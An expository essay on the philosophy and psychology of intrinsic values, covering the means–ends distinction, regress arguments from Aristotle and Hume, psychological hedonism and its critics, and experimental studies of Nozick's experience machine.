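# Whether people hold a small set of intrinsic values, and how such values can be elicited

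## What it means to value something for its own sake

People want most things as a means to something else. A woman takes a job for the money, wants the money to buy a house, and wants the house because it would make her secure. If asked why she wants security, she may give a further reason, perhaps that she sleeps badly without it, or she may say that she wants it for its own sake.

The job, the money and the house are instrumental values because she values them only for leading to something else she values. Security is an intrinsic value if she values it for its own sake and would still value it if it led to nothing else. Her silence at that point does not prove that security is an intrinsic value, because she may have further reasons that she can't put into words.

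People have long distinguished between valuing something for its own sake and valuing it for its results. In *The Republic Book II*, Plato's speakers agree that exercise, medical treatment and money-making are disagreeable and that nobody would choose them except for their results, while people want knowledge, sight and health both for themselves and for what follows from them. *A Fresh Start*, a commentary on the passage, quotes joy as the example of something people welcome for its own sake alone. Clearer Thinking's *Your intrinsic values* (2023), an article from an organisation that has surveyed people about their intrinsic values, notes that psychological research often does not separate intrinsic values from instrumental ones. For example, someone who tells a researcher that money is very important to him may value it for itself or only for what it can buy.

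### Valued and valuable

Moral philosophers mostly use "intrinsic value" to mean a kind of goodness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) is mainly about what is good in itself, in the sense that people would be morally required to favour it. This report is about what people actually value for its own sake, whether or not those things are good. Someone may value revenge for its own sake even if revenge is worth nothing, and someone else may be indifferent to a thing of great worth.

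The philosophers' work is still useful for the descriptive question, because they have thought hardest about what "for its own sake" means. Korsgaard (1983), in *Two distinctions in goodness*, argued that they had treated two contrasts as one. The contrast between ends and means, or final and instrumental goods, concerns how people value a thing. The contrast between intrinsic and extrinsic goods concerns where the value comes from. An intrinsic good has its value in itself, and an extrinsic good gets its value from something else.

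Korsgaard's best-known example is a mink coat. People who want one will not swap it for a plastic parka that keeps the cold out better, and they might list it among their lifelong wishes, next to travel or peace of mind. They therefore value it partly as an end, which makes its value final. That value is also extrinsic, because people would not care about coats if they did not feel the cold, and the coat's appeal also depends on economics and on what mink symbolises. According to Korsgaard, anyone who merges the distinction between ends and means with the distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic value will conclude that whatever is good because it is pleasant must be a mere means to pleasure.

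Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999), in *A Distinction in Value*, accept Korsgaard's conclusion but find a gap in her argument. She counts a thing's value as external when it comes from people's interest in the thing. They argue that this confuses the features for which people value the thing with whatever gives those features their value. They compare this to chess, where the position of the pieces makes a move legal, but only because people have adopted certain rules. Similarly, human desires might give a sunset its value while people value it for its colours, which belong to the sunset itself.

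Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen give a better example, a dress that belonged to Princess Diana, where the feature people value is itself a relation to something else. Admirers value the dress because it was hers, which no inspection of the cloth would reveal. An obvious objection is that they value it as a means to a feeling of connection with Diana. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen reply that a wish for connection may explain how the attitude arose without being what the attitude is about, since people who idolise Diana do not simply find the dress useful.

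Tucker's *The Pen, the Dress, and the Coat* disputes that Diana's dress has final value. It argues that the dress would lose its value if Diana had been a villain, so its value derives from the value of her life, and derivative value cannot be final. Tucker calls it sentimental value instead. He also objects that his opponents infer that a thing is valuable from the fact that it is valued. If valuing a thing as an end made it good as an end, he argues, then a thing that one person loved and another hated would be both good and bad.

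That may be right about what is valuable, but it is a much weaker objection to a description of what people value. One person can treasure the dress and another loathe it without contradiction, and a collector who came to love the dress because she loved Diana need not be keeping it to get anything. Tucker's point does show that a person's intrinsic values can depend on one another, since the collector might value the dress less if her opinion of Diana changed. "Final value" is the more exact term for the value she places on the dress. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy still uses the traditional word "intrinsic" for anything with value for its own sake, whether or not that value depends on the thing's internal features, as does this report.

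### Desires, feelings, needs and habits

People can want something without valuing it. Tenen (2022), in *How Final and Non‑Final Valuing Differ*, describes window shoppers who dream of owning what they see, and may even enjoy being tantalised, but don't see any of this as a reason to buy. On Tenen's account, a person who values a thing is disposed to see reasons to protect it, seek it out, share it or be sad at losing it. She values it for its own sake unless all of those reasons rest on a desire for it to contribute to something else, in which case she values it only for the sake of that other thing.

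Many people value pleasure for its own sake, but enjoying something is different from valuing it. A man may enjoy gloating over a rival without thinking it worth seeking, or value honesty even when it gives him no pleasure. An observer also cannot tell intrinsic values from instrumental ones by the emotions that accompany them. In Tenen's example, a driver scowls at her newly repaired car and slams the hood when it breaks down, although she values it only for transport and has another one at home.

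A psychological need also differs from a value, because it is something a person must have to do well, whether or not she values it or has heard of it. A recluse might need company and be worse off without it while sincerely placing no value on it. Habits can also produce behaviour without any valuing. Someone who still drives the old route to work after her office has moved does not care about the route, and will drop it without regret once she notices.

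### Ends with uses, and ends with parts

A person can value the same thing both for its own sake and for its uses. She may want health so that she can work and travel, and also because she thinks, in the encyclopedia's phrase, that being healthy "just is a good way to be". This makes her intrinsic values harder to elicit. If asked why she wants to be healthy, she could truthfully answer "so that I can work" without mentioning that she also values health for its own sake. Tenen describes a cyclist who values a bike because it wins races and also admires it as a piece of engineering. The cyclist admires the same sleek design that makes the bike fast, so a list of the bike's good features would not separate the two attitudes.

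Parts of an end are easy to mistake for means to it. If a listener values a certain symphony for its own sake, the train to the concert hall is a means to hearing it, but the slow movement is part of the symphony itself. G. E. Moore (1903) distinguished the two in *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the first chapter of *Principia Ethica*. Means and parts are both necessary for the good thing to exist, but a means is only causally necessary. If the laws of nature were different, the same good could exist without the means, and nothing of worth would be missing. If a part is removed, what remains is no longer the thing that had the value.

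Moore added that a thing that has value merely as part of a whole has no value of its own. In his view, the value of a whole need not equal the sum of the values of its parts. The listener may never want to hear the slow movement alone but still object strongly to a performance that leaves it out.

Tenen counts parts among the things people value for the sake of something else, such as a cup of sugar wanted for a cake. Tenen also includes signs, such as the canary a miner values because it shows that the air is safe. "For the sake of" therefore covers more than cause and effect. If a listener values something "because it's part of the symphony," an interviewer who records it as a means has misdescribed what the listener cares about.

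### The screening-off test

The definition of an intrinsic value suggests a test, which is to imagine the thing without any of its effects and ask whether it would still matter to you.

Suppose you own a large sum of money that nobody will ever accept as payment. You cannot borrow against it, giving it away would achieve nothing, nobody will know you have it, and it will not make you feel safer. Most people would stop wanting the money well before the end of that list, so they value it instrumentally. A miser who still wanted it would value it intrinsically, even if everyone else found that odd.

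People usually value pleasure for its own sake. Many would choose a pleasant hour over a blank one even if it left no memory, did nothing for their health or their mood afterwards, and made them no better at their work or kinder to their families. They would be choosing it for the pleasure itself, since the hour has no other benefit.

The test goes wrong when people overlook an effect they are still imagining. A man asked whether he would want a million in the bank if he could never spend it may well say yes, but he is still imagining the security of having the money, and perhaps the status. Money then looks like one of his intrinsic values, when he may want it only for those effects. The questioner can correct for this by naming the remaining effect, excluding it too and asking again. Nobody can be sure of having excluded every effect, so a "yes" is weaker evidence than a "no".

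A "no" can also mislead if the person has imagined away more than effects. Someone told to imagine a friendship without its effects may also remove the affection and shared time, then report that what remains is worthless. But affection and shared time are parts of a friendship, so the person is no longer judging a friendship.

Moore proposed a more drastic version of this test. According to the encyclopedia, he asked which things people would judge good if they existed "in absolute isolation". This sets aside a thing's history and relations as well as its effects. Diana's dress would fail, because in a universe containing only the dress there would have been no Diana. Setting aside only the effects keeps the dress's history, so that is a fairer test of what an admirer values.

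Tenen shows that another shortcut, asking whether the person would accept a replacement, fails in both directions. The idea behind it is that people will swap a mere means for anything that does the same job. Candace loses a ring that came from her partner's grandmother. She values it only as a means, because holding it makes her partner happy, yet no other ring will do. Conversely, a person who enjoys a song on the radio for its own sake may be content to hear it replayed a few minutes later instead.

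### Outcomes, actions and penicillin

Part of the difficulty is that English uses the same verb in "I want to save my sister's life" and "I want to give my sister penicillin", as Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, notes in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* (2007). He calls an intrinsic value a "terminal value" and first tries to define it in words, as something desirable whatever its consequences. This definition fails because a brother would not save his sister if doing so would cause a black hole to swallow the Earth, yet it seems wrong to conclude that he never cared about her life for its own sake.

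So Yudkowsky turns to a simple model of choice. It has four ingredients: a list of possible outcomes, a list of possible actions, a utility (a number) for each outcome, and the probability of each outcome given each action. The worth of an action, its expected utility, comes from the other numbers:

EU(action) = the sum, over all outcomes, of U(outcome) × P(outcome given action)

The sister has pneumonia. Suppose her living has utility 1 and her dying has utility 0. She has a 0.9 chance of living with penicillin and a 0.3 chance without it. Giving the drug is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, and withholding it is worth 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3, so the brother gives her the penicillin.

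The utilities in this model represent intrinsic values. The drug has no utility of its own, and its appeal comes entirely from the probabilities, which represent the brother's beliefs about the world. Suppose he became convinced that penicillin makes pneumonia worse, and swapped the two sets of probabilities. The injection would then be worth 0.3 and withholding it 0.9, so he would fight to keep the syringe away from his sister, even though he valued her life as much as before. The model can also accommodate the black hole case, because "she recovers and the Earth is destroyed" counts as a single outcome with a very low utility.

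In this bare version, actions lead directly to outcomes, with no steps in between for a person to value. Instrumental values return once the model includes chains of causes. If one state of affairs reliably leads to another that the person wants, aiming at the first saves effort. Yudkowsky treats instrumental value as this kind of shortcut, which people should drop when the first state would not lead to the second. For example, someone who needs to get into her car to buy chocolate does not tear the door off with a steam shovel, and she does not get into the car if the shop has no chocolate.

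Separating outcomes from actions also shows the flaw in a common argument that people care only about their own states of mind. A philosopher who holds this view says that a mother helps her son for the happiness of believing he is well. When someone mentions a mother who dies pushing her son out of the path of a truck, the philosopher answers that she must have felt the decision was important. Yudkowsky calls this a type error, a programmer's term for putting one kind of quantity where another belongs. The philosopher's claim was about utilities, meaning which futures she prefers, but the answer is about how highly she ranked an action when she chose it. In the model, everyone picks the action they rank highest, whatever futures they prefer, so the ranking is no evidence of selfishness.

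The model is an idealisation and has limitations. It attaches value only to outcomes, so it must represent an admirer's love of Diana's dress as a preference for futures in which the dress survives. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen resist that kind of translation, arguing that people want the dress to survive because they value the dress, not the other way round. An outcome's label can also leave unclear what a person values about it. "Sister lives" has utility 1 in the example, but the label does not specify whether her brother values her life, her company or his own relief. He would have to screen these off from one another to find out.

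Yudkowsky does not assume that people immediately know what they value for its own sake. A campaigner who wants to ban guns to reduce crime may take a moment to see that reducing crime is not an intrinsic value either, but a means to protecting people's lives and happiness. An opponent may appeal to freedom, which might be an intrinsic value for that person or a means to something else. Yudkowsky thinks people can often work out which it is by considering hypothetical choices, but he warns that misleading dilemmas and gaps in reasoning make this process prone to error.

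## Whether chains of reasons must end in something valued for itself

People often explain why they want something by naming something else they want, and they can usually explain that too. According to an old argument, these explanations must stop somewhere, and they can only stop at something the person wants for its own sake. If so, anyone who wants anything has at least one intrinsic value. Philosophers call this a regress argument because it depends on whether the reasons could go back for ever.

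### Aristotle's sentence and Hume's exercise

Aristotle gives a version of this argument in one difficult sentence at the start of Book I, chapter 2 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*. He supposes that people aim at some end that they wish for because of itself, and that they wish for everything else because of that end. He also supposes that people do not choose everything because of something else. If they did, the choosing would "go on without limit" and desire would be "empty and futile", in the translation quoted in *Aristotle on the Best Good* (Vranas, 2005).

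The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume argues that one thing cannot always be the reason for desiring another, so people must desire something for its own sake. In *Concerning Moral Sentiment*, an appendix to his *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals*, he imagines asking a man why he exercises. The man says he wants to keep his health, because sickness is painful. If asked why he hates pain, he can give no reason. He might instead say that he needs his health for his work, works for money, and wants money because it buys pleasure. Hume thinks it absurd to ask why he wants pleasure.

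As a claim about one person, the argument has four premises:

1. She wants at least one thing.
2. She wants each thing for its own sake, for the sake of something else she wants, or both.
3. Her reasons do not go on for ever.
4. Her reasons do not form a loop, in which she wants A for the sake of B and B for the sake of A.

A person who keeps asking what she wants each thing for must therefore reach something she wants, but not for the sake of anything else. She wants that thing for its own sake, so she has at least one intrinsic value. Aristotle and Hume both argue against an endless series of reasons, but in these passages neither mentions chains that loop back on themselves.

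Hume wanted to show that reason alone cannot give people their ultimate ends. The man can learn by reasoning that exercise will keep him healthy, but reasoning cannot make him hate pain. Piper (1988), in *Hume on Rational Final Ends*, objects that this view allows any end, including that of John Rawls's imaginary man who wants nothing more than to count blades of grass. That is a problem for a theory of rationality, but a description of what people value should allow for such a man. Both of Hume's chains stop at pleasure or pain, as psychological hedonism would predict, but the four premises do not require this.

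### Where "why?" runs out

In *Intention*, the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe (1957) asks what brings a series of "why?" questions to a stop. She defines intentional actions as those to which a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies. In her main example, a man moves his arm up and down to pump water, pumps to refill a house's water supply, and refills it to poison the people inside. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the answer to such a question often redescribes the same action. Moving his arm is how the man pumps, so that step does not lead from one thing he wants to a separate thing.

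Anscombe accepts that people can sometimes answer "for no particular reason" when asked why they are acting, but she argues that if this were always their answer, there would be no intentional action. She concludes that some chains of reasons must exist, but rejects Aristotle's proof that they lead to a final end.

Anscombe holds that a chain of reasons stops when the person describes what he wants in a way that shows what is desirable about it. Gosling's *Desirability Characterisations* illustrates this with a farmer going to market to buy a Jersey cow, who explains that any farm like his could do with one. It would be silly to ask him why he wants something he could do with. Anscombe thinks many different descriptions can end the questions in this way, and none of them is compulsory. One of her examples is a Nazi who thinks it befits a Nazi to spend his last hour killing Jews. His answer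 leaves no room for a further "what for?", although people can still attack his reasoning.

Gosling doubts that an answer that satisfies a questioner always gives a person's final reason. He imagines a man who lives for the pleasures of eating and becomes convinced that only healthy food is enjoyable. The man now buys a nut cutlet "because it is healthy". A questioner who stopped there would take him for a hypochondriac, but he still wants the food for pleasure.

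Gosling's breakfast example is a bigger problem for the regress argument. A traveller is looking for a restaurant because he wants breakfast, but he has never considered what he wants breakfast for. If someone suggests that it is pleasant or keeps him going through the morning, he may agree, but he did not set out for either reason. He also does not consider breakfast desirable in itself, but always has it. His chain of reasons stops at a habit, so it is a counterexample to the premise that people want each thing either for its own sake or for something else.

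The best reply is to limit the argument to things a person values, meaning things she sees reason to pursue. If the traveller thought about breakfast, he might find that he wants it for the energy, or for itself, or that he does not care about it. This restriction saves the premise but narrows the conclusion, which no longer covers people who act purely from habit.

### The chains as a graph

The argument is easier to check as a diagram in which each dot is a thing a person values, and an arrow runs from one dot to another if she values the first thing for the sake of the second. An end point is a dot with no arrow leaving it.

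Suppose Hume's man gives both of his answers about health. His diagram then has six dots and five arrows:

- exercise → health
- health → avoiding pain
- health → work
- work → money
- money → pleasure

It has two end points, avoiding pain and pleasure.

If such a diagram has a finite number of dots and no loops, every chain leads to an end point, which is a dot with no arrow leaving it. If you start at any dot and follow the arrows, you can never return to a dot you have already visited, because there are no loops. With *n* dots, you therefore reach an end point after at most *n* − 1 moves.

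The proof shows that there is at least one end point, but not how many there are. A person who values 100 things has one end point if she values 99 of them only as means to the other one, happiness. She has 50 if the things form 50 separate pairs, with one member of each pair a means to the other. She has 100 if she values each thing only for its own sake. All three diagrams are finite and free of loops.

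Counting end points would not be a reliable way to count intrinsic values either, because people value some things both for themselves and for what they lead to, as Aristotle says of honour and pleasure. In an example that Vranas repeats, a cellist plays for its own sake and also to contribute to a string quartet. Her playing is one of her intrinsic values, but it is not an end point because she also values it for what it contributes to the quartet. If every end point is an intrinsic value, the number of end points gives only a minimum for the number of intrinsic values.

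### From many ends to one

All roads end somewhere, but it does not follow that they all end in the same place. The corresponding mistake about reasons is to move from "every chain has an end" to "one end has every chain". Writing E(c, x) for "chain c ends in x", the two claims are:

- ∀c ∃x E(c, x): for every chain, there is something in which it ends.
- ∃x ∀c E(c, x): there is one thing in which every chain ends.

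The person with 50 separate pairs is a counterexample to the inference, because each of her chains ends in a different thing.

Scholars disagree about whether Aristotle made this mistake. According to Vranas, Anscombe and the philosopher Peter Geach are among those who think he did. Other commentators reply that Aristotle only supposes there is a single end and does not claim to have proved it. But then it is unclear why he adds that people do not choose everything because of something else.

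Vranas, building on earlier work by Michael Wedin, argues that Aristotle needs both suppositions, that people pursue every end for the sake of one end, *a*, and that they pursue some end for the sake of nothing else. Every end other than *a* serves *a*, so only *a* can be the end that serves nothing else. No second end *b* could have everything serving it, because *a* would then serve *b*, and *a* serves nothing else. Aristotle can therefore speak of "the" best good without committing the fallacy.

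On this reading, Aristotle assumes that there is a single end, so that claim needs its own support. He begins to support it by ordering pursuits by what they serve. Bridle-making serves horsemanship, horsemanship serves generalship, and political science rules over the other pursuits. This may describe how a city organises its work, but it is weak evidence about an individual, whose love of music need not serve any of her other goals. *The Alleged Fallacy in Nicomachean Ethics I.2*, a conference abstract, proposes that Aristotle was describing one branching tree of pursuits with a single end at the top. Other trees could have different ends, so the abstract's reading does not commit him to a single end for everything.

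Vranas finds a subtler mistake in Aristotle's sentence. Aristotle infers that if reasons do not go on forever, people must pursue something for the sake of nothing else. That does not follow, because the reasons could form a loop. Vranas thinks several commentators missed this gap, including Thomas Aquinas in the thirteenth century.

### Endless chains and loops

Aristotle objected that an endless chain of reasons would make desire futile. This does not prove that nobody has such a chain, since some people's desires may well be futile. A better reason to doubt that anyone has one is that people have finite minds and can hold only so many separate goals. An investor might still follow a rule that produces new goals endlessly, wanting each pound only to make the next one. But it is more natural to say that he wants his fortune to keep growing, and that single goal could be an intrinsic value.

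Loops are harder to exclude. A man may work in order to live and live in order to work. Adding dates removes some of these loops, because Monday's wages buy Tuesday's food, which gives him the strength for Wednesday's work. But two goals can support each other at the same time. Someone might want to be fit so that she can dance, and want to dance to stay fit.

Richard Kraut tries to rule out loops in Aristotle's theory. On his reading, Aristotle holds that if people desire A for the sake of B, then B is more desirable than A, so they cannot also desire B for the sake of A. Vranas replies that the same principle would prevent people from desiring anything for its own sake, because nothing is more desirable than itself. Requiring only that B be at least as desirable as A would avoid this problem, but it would make loops possible again.

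Vranas quotes a more promising reply from Sarah Broadie and Christopher Rowe, that a person in a loop could get everything she desires and still get nothing she really wants. Suppose the man values work only for keeping him alive and values life only for letting him work. Each goal explains why he pursues the other, but neither explains why he pursues the pair at all. In Yudkowsky's expected-utility model, a man with no intrinsic values would give every outcome the same utility, so all his actions would have equal expected utility and he would have no reason to choose work over staying in bed.

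This reply still leaves the chain without an end point. If the man also enjoys his work for its own sake, his reasons still form a loop, but one that contains an intrinsic value. Loops therefore refute the claim that every chain has a last member, but it remains plausible that every chain includes something the person values for itself. The reply also doesn't prove that nobody is caught in a purely instrumental loop. Someone could stay in one from habit, although he would probably struggle to say why it mattered to him.

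### Ends that people choose for a purpose

Hume's argument seems to imply that people simply find themselves with their ultimate ends. Schmidtz (2008), in *Choosing Ends*, argues that people can choose such ends for a reason. In his example, the teenage Kate wants a career but doesn't know which one. She settles on surgery partly to achieve that goal, and comes to care about being a surgeon for its own sake. Schmidtz calls her earlier goal of settling on a career a "maieutic" end, from the Greek for midwifery, because people achieve such a goal by acquiring other ends.

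One objection is that Kate must value surgery as a means, since she chose it in order to have a career. Schmidtz replies that her reason for choosing an end can differ from her reason for pursuing it later. If she had become a surgeon only for prestige, she would lose her reason to continue once she stopped wanting prestige. Her teenage goal is different, because she achieved it when she settled on surgery. She no longer needs to pursue that goal, but she can still be devoted to her work. Schmidtz considers it an empirical question whether people keep pursuing an end for the same reasons they chose it.

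He then builds a loop in which every goal has a justification:

- Kate chooses surgery in order to settle on a career.
- Settling on a career gives her something to live for.
- Having something to live for strengthens her will to survive.
- Surviving allows her to pursue surgery.

Schmidtz presents this loop of reasons as a challenge to Bernard Williams's view that at least one reason must stand without the support of a further reason. The loop also seems to challenge the regress argument, because it has no end point.

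But the links in Schmidtz's loop mean different things. The link from surgery to a career represents why Kate made surgery her goal, whereas an arrow in the earlier diagram represents what she values a thing for now. If the diagram includes only her present reasons, surgery can be an end point. Schmidtz himself says people pursue final ends, his term for intrinsic values, for their own sake. His loop may show that Kate's intrinsic values can be justified, but not that she could have none.

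In *On the Usefulness of Final Ends*, Harry Frankfurt (2009) holds that having a final end can be useful because it gives a person something meaningful to do. This adds to the familiar view that a thing is useful because it is a means to some further end. In a passage that Schmidtz quotes, Frankfurt compares a life in which a person brings about a great benefit just by pressing a button with one in which she pursues something of smaller value through complex and varied activity. He thinks the second life would be more meaningful.

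Final ends help make people's lives meaningful, but only if people care about those ends for their own sake and not merely as means to a meaningful life. Someone who takes up beekeeping purely to have a purpose, and remains indifferent to the bees and the honey, still lacks one. Schmidtz similarly says that people find happiness by achieving things they care about independently of happiness. Frankfurt also argues that a person cannot begin to ask how to live unless he already cares about something.

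### Dewey's moving ends

The American philosopher John Dewey rejected a fixed line between means and ends. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that the solution to one problem becomes the source of another, and that an end in one context is a means in another. He therefore thought it a mistake to look for a timeless list of things to pursue for their own sake.

Dewey thought that people acquire their aims through activity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Moral Philosophy* gives his example of a newborn who first cries from hunger without any aim, then notices that crying brings food, and only then cries in order to be fed. Adults also revise their aims as they learn what the means involve. A student who wants to be a concert pianist may give up the idea when she discovers how many hours she would have to spend alone. In a passage quoted by McDonald,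 Dewey judges how much someone values an end by the care he gives to the means, whatever he says about it, so a student who never practises may not value a musical career very much.

The thesis *Rational Deliberation of Ends* develops a similar idea from Aristotle. It argues that people can make a vague end more specific by looking for the version that best fits their other ends, and that they can deliberate about ultimate ends in the same way. The would-be pianist might decide that what she wants is to play chamber music with friends. Her other ends help determine what this one is, so her reasoning does not run in one direction from a fixed end to the means.

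The best reply to Dewey is that people can revise their ends and still have intrinsic values at each moment. The student's diagram may have different end points next year, but the proof applies to both diagrams. Dewey accepted that people can value things for their own sake. In a chapter on schooling, published by the reading site Owl Eyes as *Educational Values*, he wrote that arithmetic as well as poetry should at some point be "a good to be appreciated on its own account". His criticism is much stronger against the idea that a person's intrinsic values are permanent.

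Monroe Beardsley went further and argued that all value is extrinsic. He claimed that even if something had intrinsic value, nobody could know it, so the idea could play no part in reasoning about value. The encyclopedia replies that even if people couldn't know whether something has intrinsic value, it wouldn't follow that nothing has it. Beardsley was writing about what is good, but the same reply applies to what a person values, because she may value something for its own sake without being able to identify it.

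The regress argument therefore shows, at most, that a person who values anything values something for its own sake. She could have one such value or a hundred, and they could change over her life. Anyone who thinks people have few intrinsic values needs a separate argument, such as the hedonist's claim that every chain ends in pleasure or the absence of pain.

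## Whether happiness is the only thing people value for itself

If people value only one thing for itself, the usual candidate is happiness, in the sense of pleasure. The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham wrote in 1789 that nature had placed people under "two sovereign masters, pain, and pleasure". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hedonism* uses both words broadly, so that pleasure includes relief and quiet contentment, and pain includes boredom, grief and guilt.

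Psychological hedonism is the claim that people ultimately desire only their own pleasure and the absence of pain. In full, it makes two claims about every person:

1. Whatever she desires for its own sake is her own pleasure or the absence of her own pain.
2. She desires anything else only because she thinks it will or might bring her pleasure or spare her pain.

The theory concerns what people expect, so a man who steps into a scalding shower doesn't disprove it if he thought the water would be pleasantly warm. It is much stronger than the claim that pleasure and pain always have some influence on behaviour, which most philosophers accept, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Pleasure could influence every decision a person makes even if she also valued other things for their own sake. Bentham also believed that only pleasure is good, but that is a separate claim about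 what is valuable.

### Why people believe it

One reason to accept hedonism is that "why?" questions often stop at a feeling, as they did with Hume's man, who could not explain why he hated pain. But some stop at the pleasure of someone other than the speaker. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone explains that it is good to help others because it meets their needs, that meeting their needs is good because it pleases them, and that it "just is good that people be pleased". A hedonist has to add that the speaker wants other people to be pleased only because it pleases her, and nothing in her answers supports that.

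People usually enjoy getting what they want, whatever it is, and this is a second argument that happiness is the only thing they value for itself. But it doesn't follow that they wanted it for the enjoyment, which could be a side effect, as worn shoes are a side effect of walking.

Hedonism would also explain how people compare very different things. Suppose a woman can spend the weekend with her father or finish writing her novel. If she values both only for the pleasure they bring, she can choose by judging which will bring more. If she values family and achievement each for itself, it is less clear how she weighs one against the other.

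A person can rank two options without valuing them for the same thing. The utilities in Yudkowsky's model of choice need not measure something the outcomes have in common. Shops price bread and haircuts in the same currency, though the two have little else in common. The encyclopedia's article on hedonism adds that a single motive is easy to find if one looks for it. Someone could describe every human action as an attempt to survive, or to live with integrity, and either theory would be as unified as hedonism.

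### Butler's objection

Joseph Butler, an English bishop, pointed out in his *Fifteen Sermons* (1729) that people desire esteem, knowledge and being loved, none of which is pleasure. He also argued that many pleasures depend on such desires. A candidate who wins an election is delighted because she wanted to win, while someone who entered as a joke might feel no pleasure. If the pleasure depends on a desire to win, it seems the desire must come first.

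The American philosopher Joel Feinberg used a story about Abraham Lincoln to make the same point. Lincoln was arguing in a coach that all men act from selfishness when he saw some piglets drowning. He stopped the coach and rescued them, then explained that this had been selfish too, because he would have had no peace of mind all day if he had left them. Feinberg asked why the piglets' deaths would have disturbed Lincoln if he cared nothing about them.

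Hedonists can reply that the candidate wants to win only as a means to pleasure. In *Unto Others* (1998), the philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson, who reject hedonism, agree that Butler's argument does not rule this out. They note that a desire for food leads to eating, which leads to pleasure, but that the desire for food might itself have come from a desire for pleasure.

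This reply works well for food, because a baby can enjoy a sweet taste before she has ever wanted one, and then want more. It is less convincing for the election. A candidate who wants to win only for the pleasure needs some reason to expect that winning will please her, and the obvious reason is that she already cares about winning. A hedonist would have to say that she enjoyed applause in the past and expects to enjoy it again. That may be true of some candidates, but it is hard to believe of someone who campaigns for a law that will take effect after her death.

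Butler's example of revenge is also a problem for hedonists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* classifies the desire to harm an enemy as neither self-interested nor kind. A man may ruin himself to ruin a rival, so people could have ultimate desires for something other than their own pleasure even if nobody ever acted from kindness.

### Feinberg's objection

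Hedonists can explain away almost any counterexample. If a soldier chooses a painful death to save his comrades, they can say he expected a joyful afterlife, or did it for a half-second of pleasure at being a hero. If a dying woman clings to life although she expects mostly pain, they can say she secretly hopes for some pleasure. Feinberg objected that hedonists present their theory as a discovery about human beings but allow no behaviour to count against it. If the theory fits every possible action, observing what people do does not support it.

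Feinberg also asked what a person would be like if he wanted nothing but happiness. His imaginary Jones has a passionate desire to be happy but no interest in nature, art, sport, politics or other people. Jones seems unable to satisfy this desire, since he cares about none of the things that make people happy. Hedonists can answer that Jones could still enjoy a hot bath, and that ordinary people have learned to pursue other things because these have pleased them. The example is therefore a stronger objection to aiming directly at pleasure than to the two-part theory, which allows people to want many things as means.

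Hedonism can be tested if its defenders say in advance what pleasures a person expects. For example, it predicts that someone offered far more pleasure in exchange for everything else she cares about will accept. Hedonists who instead invent a hidden pleasure whenever they need one do make the theory unfalsifiable.

### The experience machine

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the American philosopher Robert Nozick imagined being offered a machine that would stimulate your brain so that you seemed to be writing a great novel or making a friend, while your body floated in a tank. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* quotes his fuller 1989 version, in which you would connect for life and forget having done so. Other people can connect too, so nobody needs you to stay behind.

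Nozick expected most people to refuse to plug into the experience machine. The Rotman Institute of Philosophy explains that he thought people want the experience of doing things because they first want to do them. This resembles Butler's point, since someone who longs to write a novel wants the novel to exist.

Philosophers have mostly used the experience machine to argue against the theory that only pleasure and pain make a life good or bad for the person living it. But a refusal is also evidence about what people value. If someone believes the machine would give her much more pleasure and still turns it down, she seems to value something else. Matthew Silverstein defended hedonism by arguing that pleasure shapes all desires, including the desire to stay in reality. Even if he is right about where that desire came from, a person may now want to live in reality for its own sake.

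Hedonists could also say that people refuse the tank because the thought of it frightens them, much as some people avoid the dentist even though they would be better off going. They would be pursuing pleasure short-sightedly, but they would still be motivated only by a feeling.

### What people choose

Felipe De Brigard, a philosopher, reversed the offer in an experiment published in 2010. He asked students to imagine learning that their whole lives so far had taken place in a machine, and that they could now leave it. He gave each of three versions to 24 students, and The Chronicle of Higher Education reported how many chose reality:

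- 54% when they knew nothing about their real lives
- 13% when they were really prisoners in a maximum security prison
- 50% when they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco

With groups this small, the difference between 54% and 50% is one student. De Brigard concluded that people prefer to keep the life they have, whether or not it is real. Psychologists call an irrational preference for leaving things as they are "status quo bias". Nozick's readers believe they live in reality, so the same bias would lead them to refuse the machine even if they placed no value on reality. De Brigard still defends this explanation in *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025).

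The prison result is weak evidence for status quo bias, because someone who valued reality a great deal might still prefer a pleasant illusion to prison. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy nonetheless cites the 13% as if it were the main finding. The Monaco result is stronger evidence, because half of the students turned down a life that was both real and luxurious.

In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2013) tried to remove the bias. When he tested Nozick's scenario, 66 of 79 students (84%) chose reality. He then wrote a version about a stranger called Boris, who has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and had nearly all his most enjoyable experiences there. He asked students to choose the life that would be best for Boris, ignoring the effects on anyone else. Of the 77 who answered, about 55% chose the machine.

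Status quo bias explains only part of that shift. Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, divides the change of about 40 percentage points into three steps. Removing other distractions from Nozick's story accounted for 16 points, asking about a stranger for 12, and giving Boris a past in the machine for the remaining 12. The distractions matter because about a third of those who refused Nozick's machine gave reasons that contradicted the story's assumptions, such as a fear that the machine would malfunction.

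Basil Smith (2011) interpreted De Brigard's results differently. People who leave the machine lose every friend they have ever known, so those who choose to stay may be protecting something they value rather than showing bias. Weijers tested how much relationships matter with American adults recruited online. Of 140 people offered a machine with a much more enjoyable life, 58% said they should stay out. He told another 101 people that their family and friends had already entered separate machines and that they would never see them again. Of these, 32% said they should stay out. In *There's No Place Like Home*, Weijers (2019) takes the results to show that reality matters less to people than their relationships do, even simulated ones.

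Status quo bias therefore weakens Nozick's argument that people refuse the experience machine because they value reality, but it gives little support to psychological hedonism. A student who gives up a happier life in Monaco to keep the one she knows is not choosing the most pleasure, unless she expects the move to make her miserable. If she stays to keep her friends, she may value them for their own sake.

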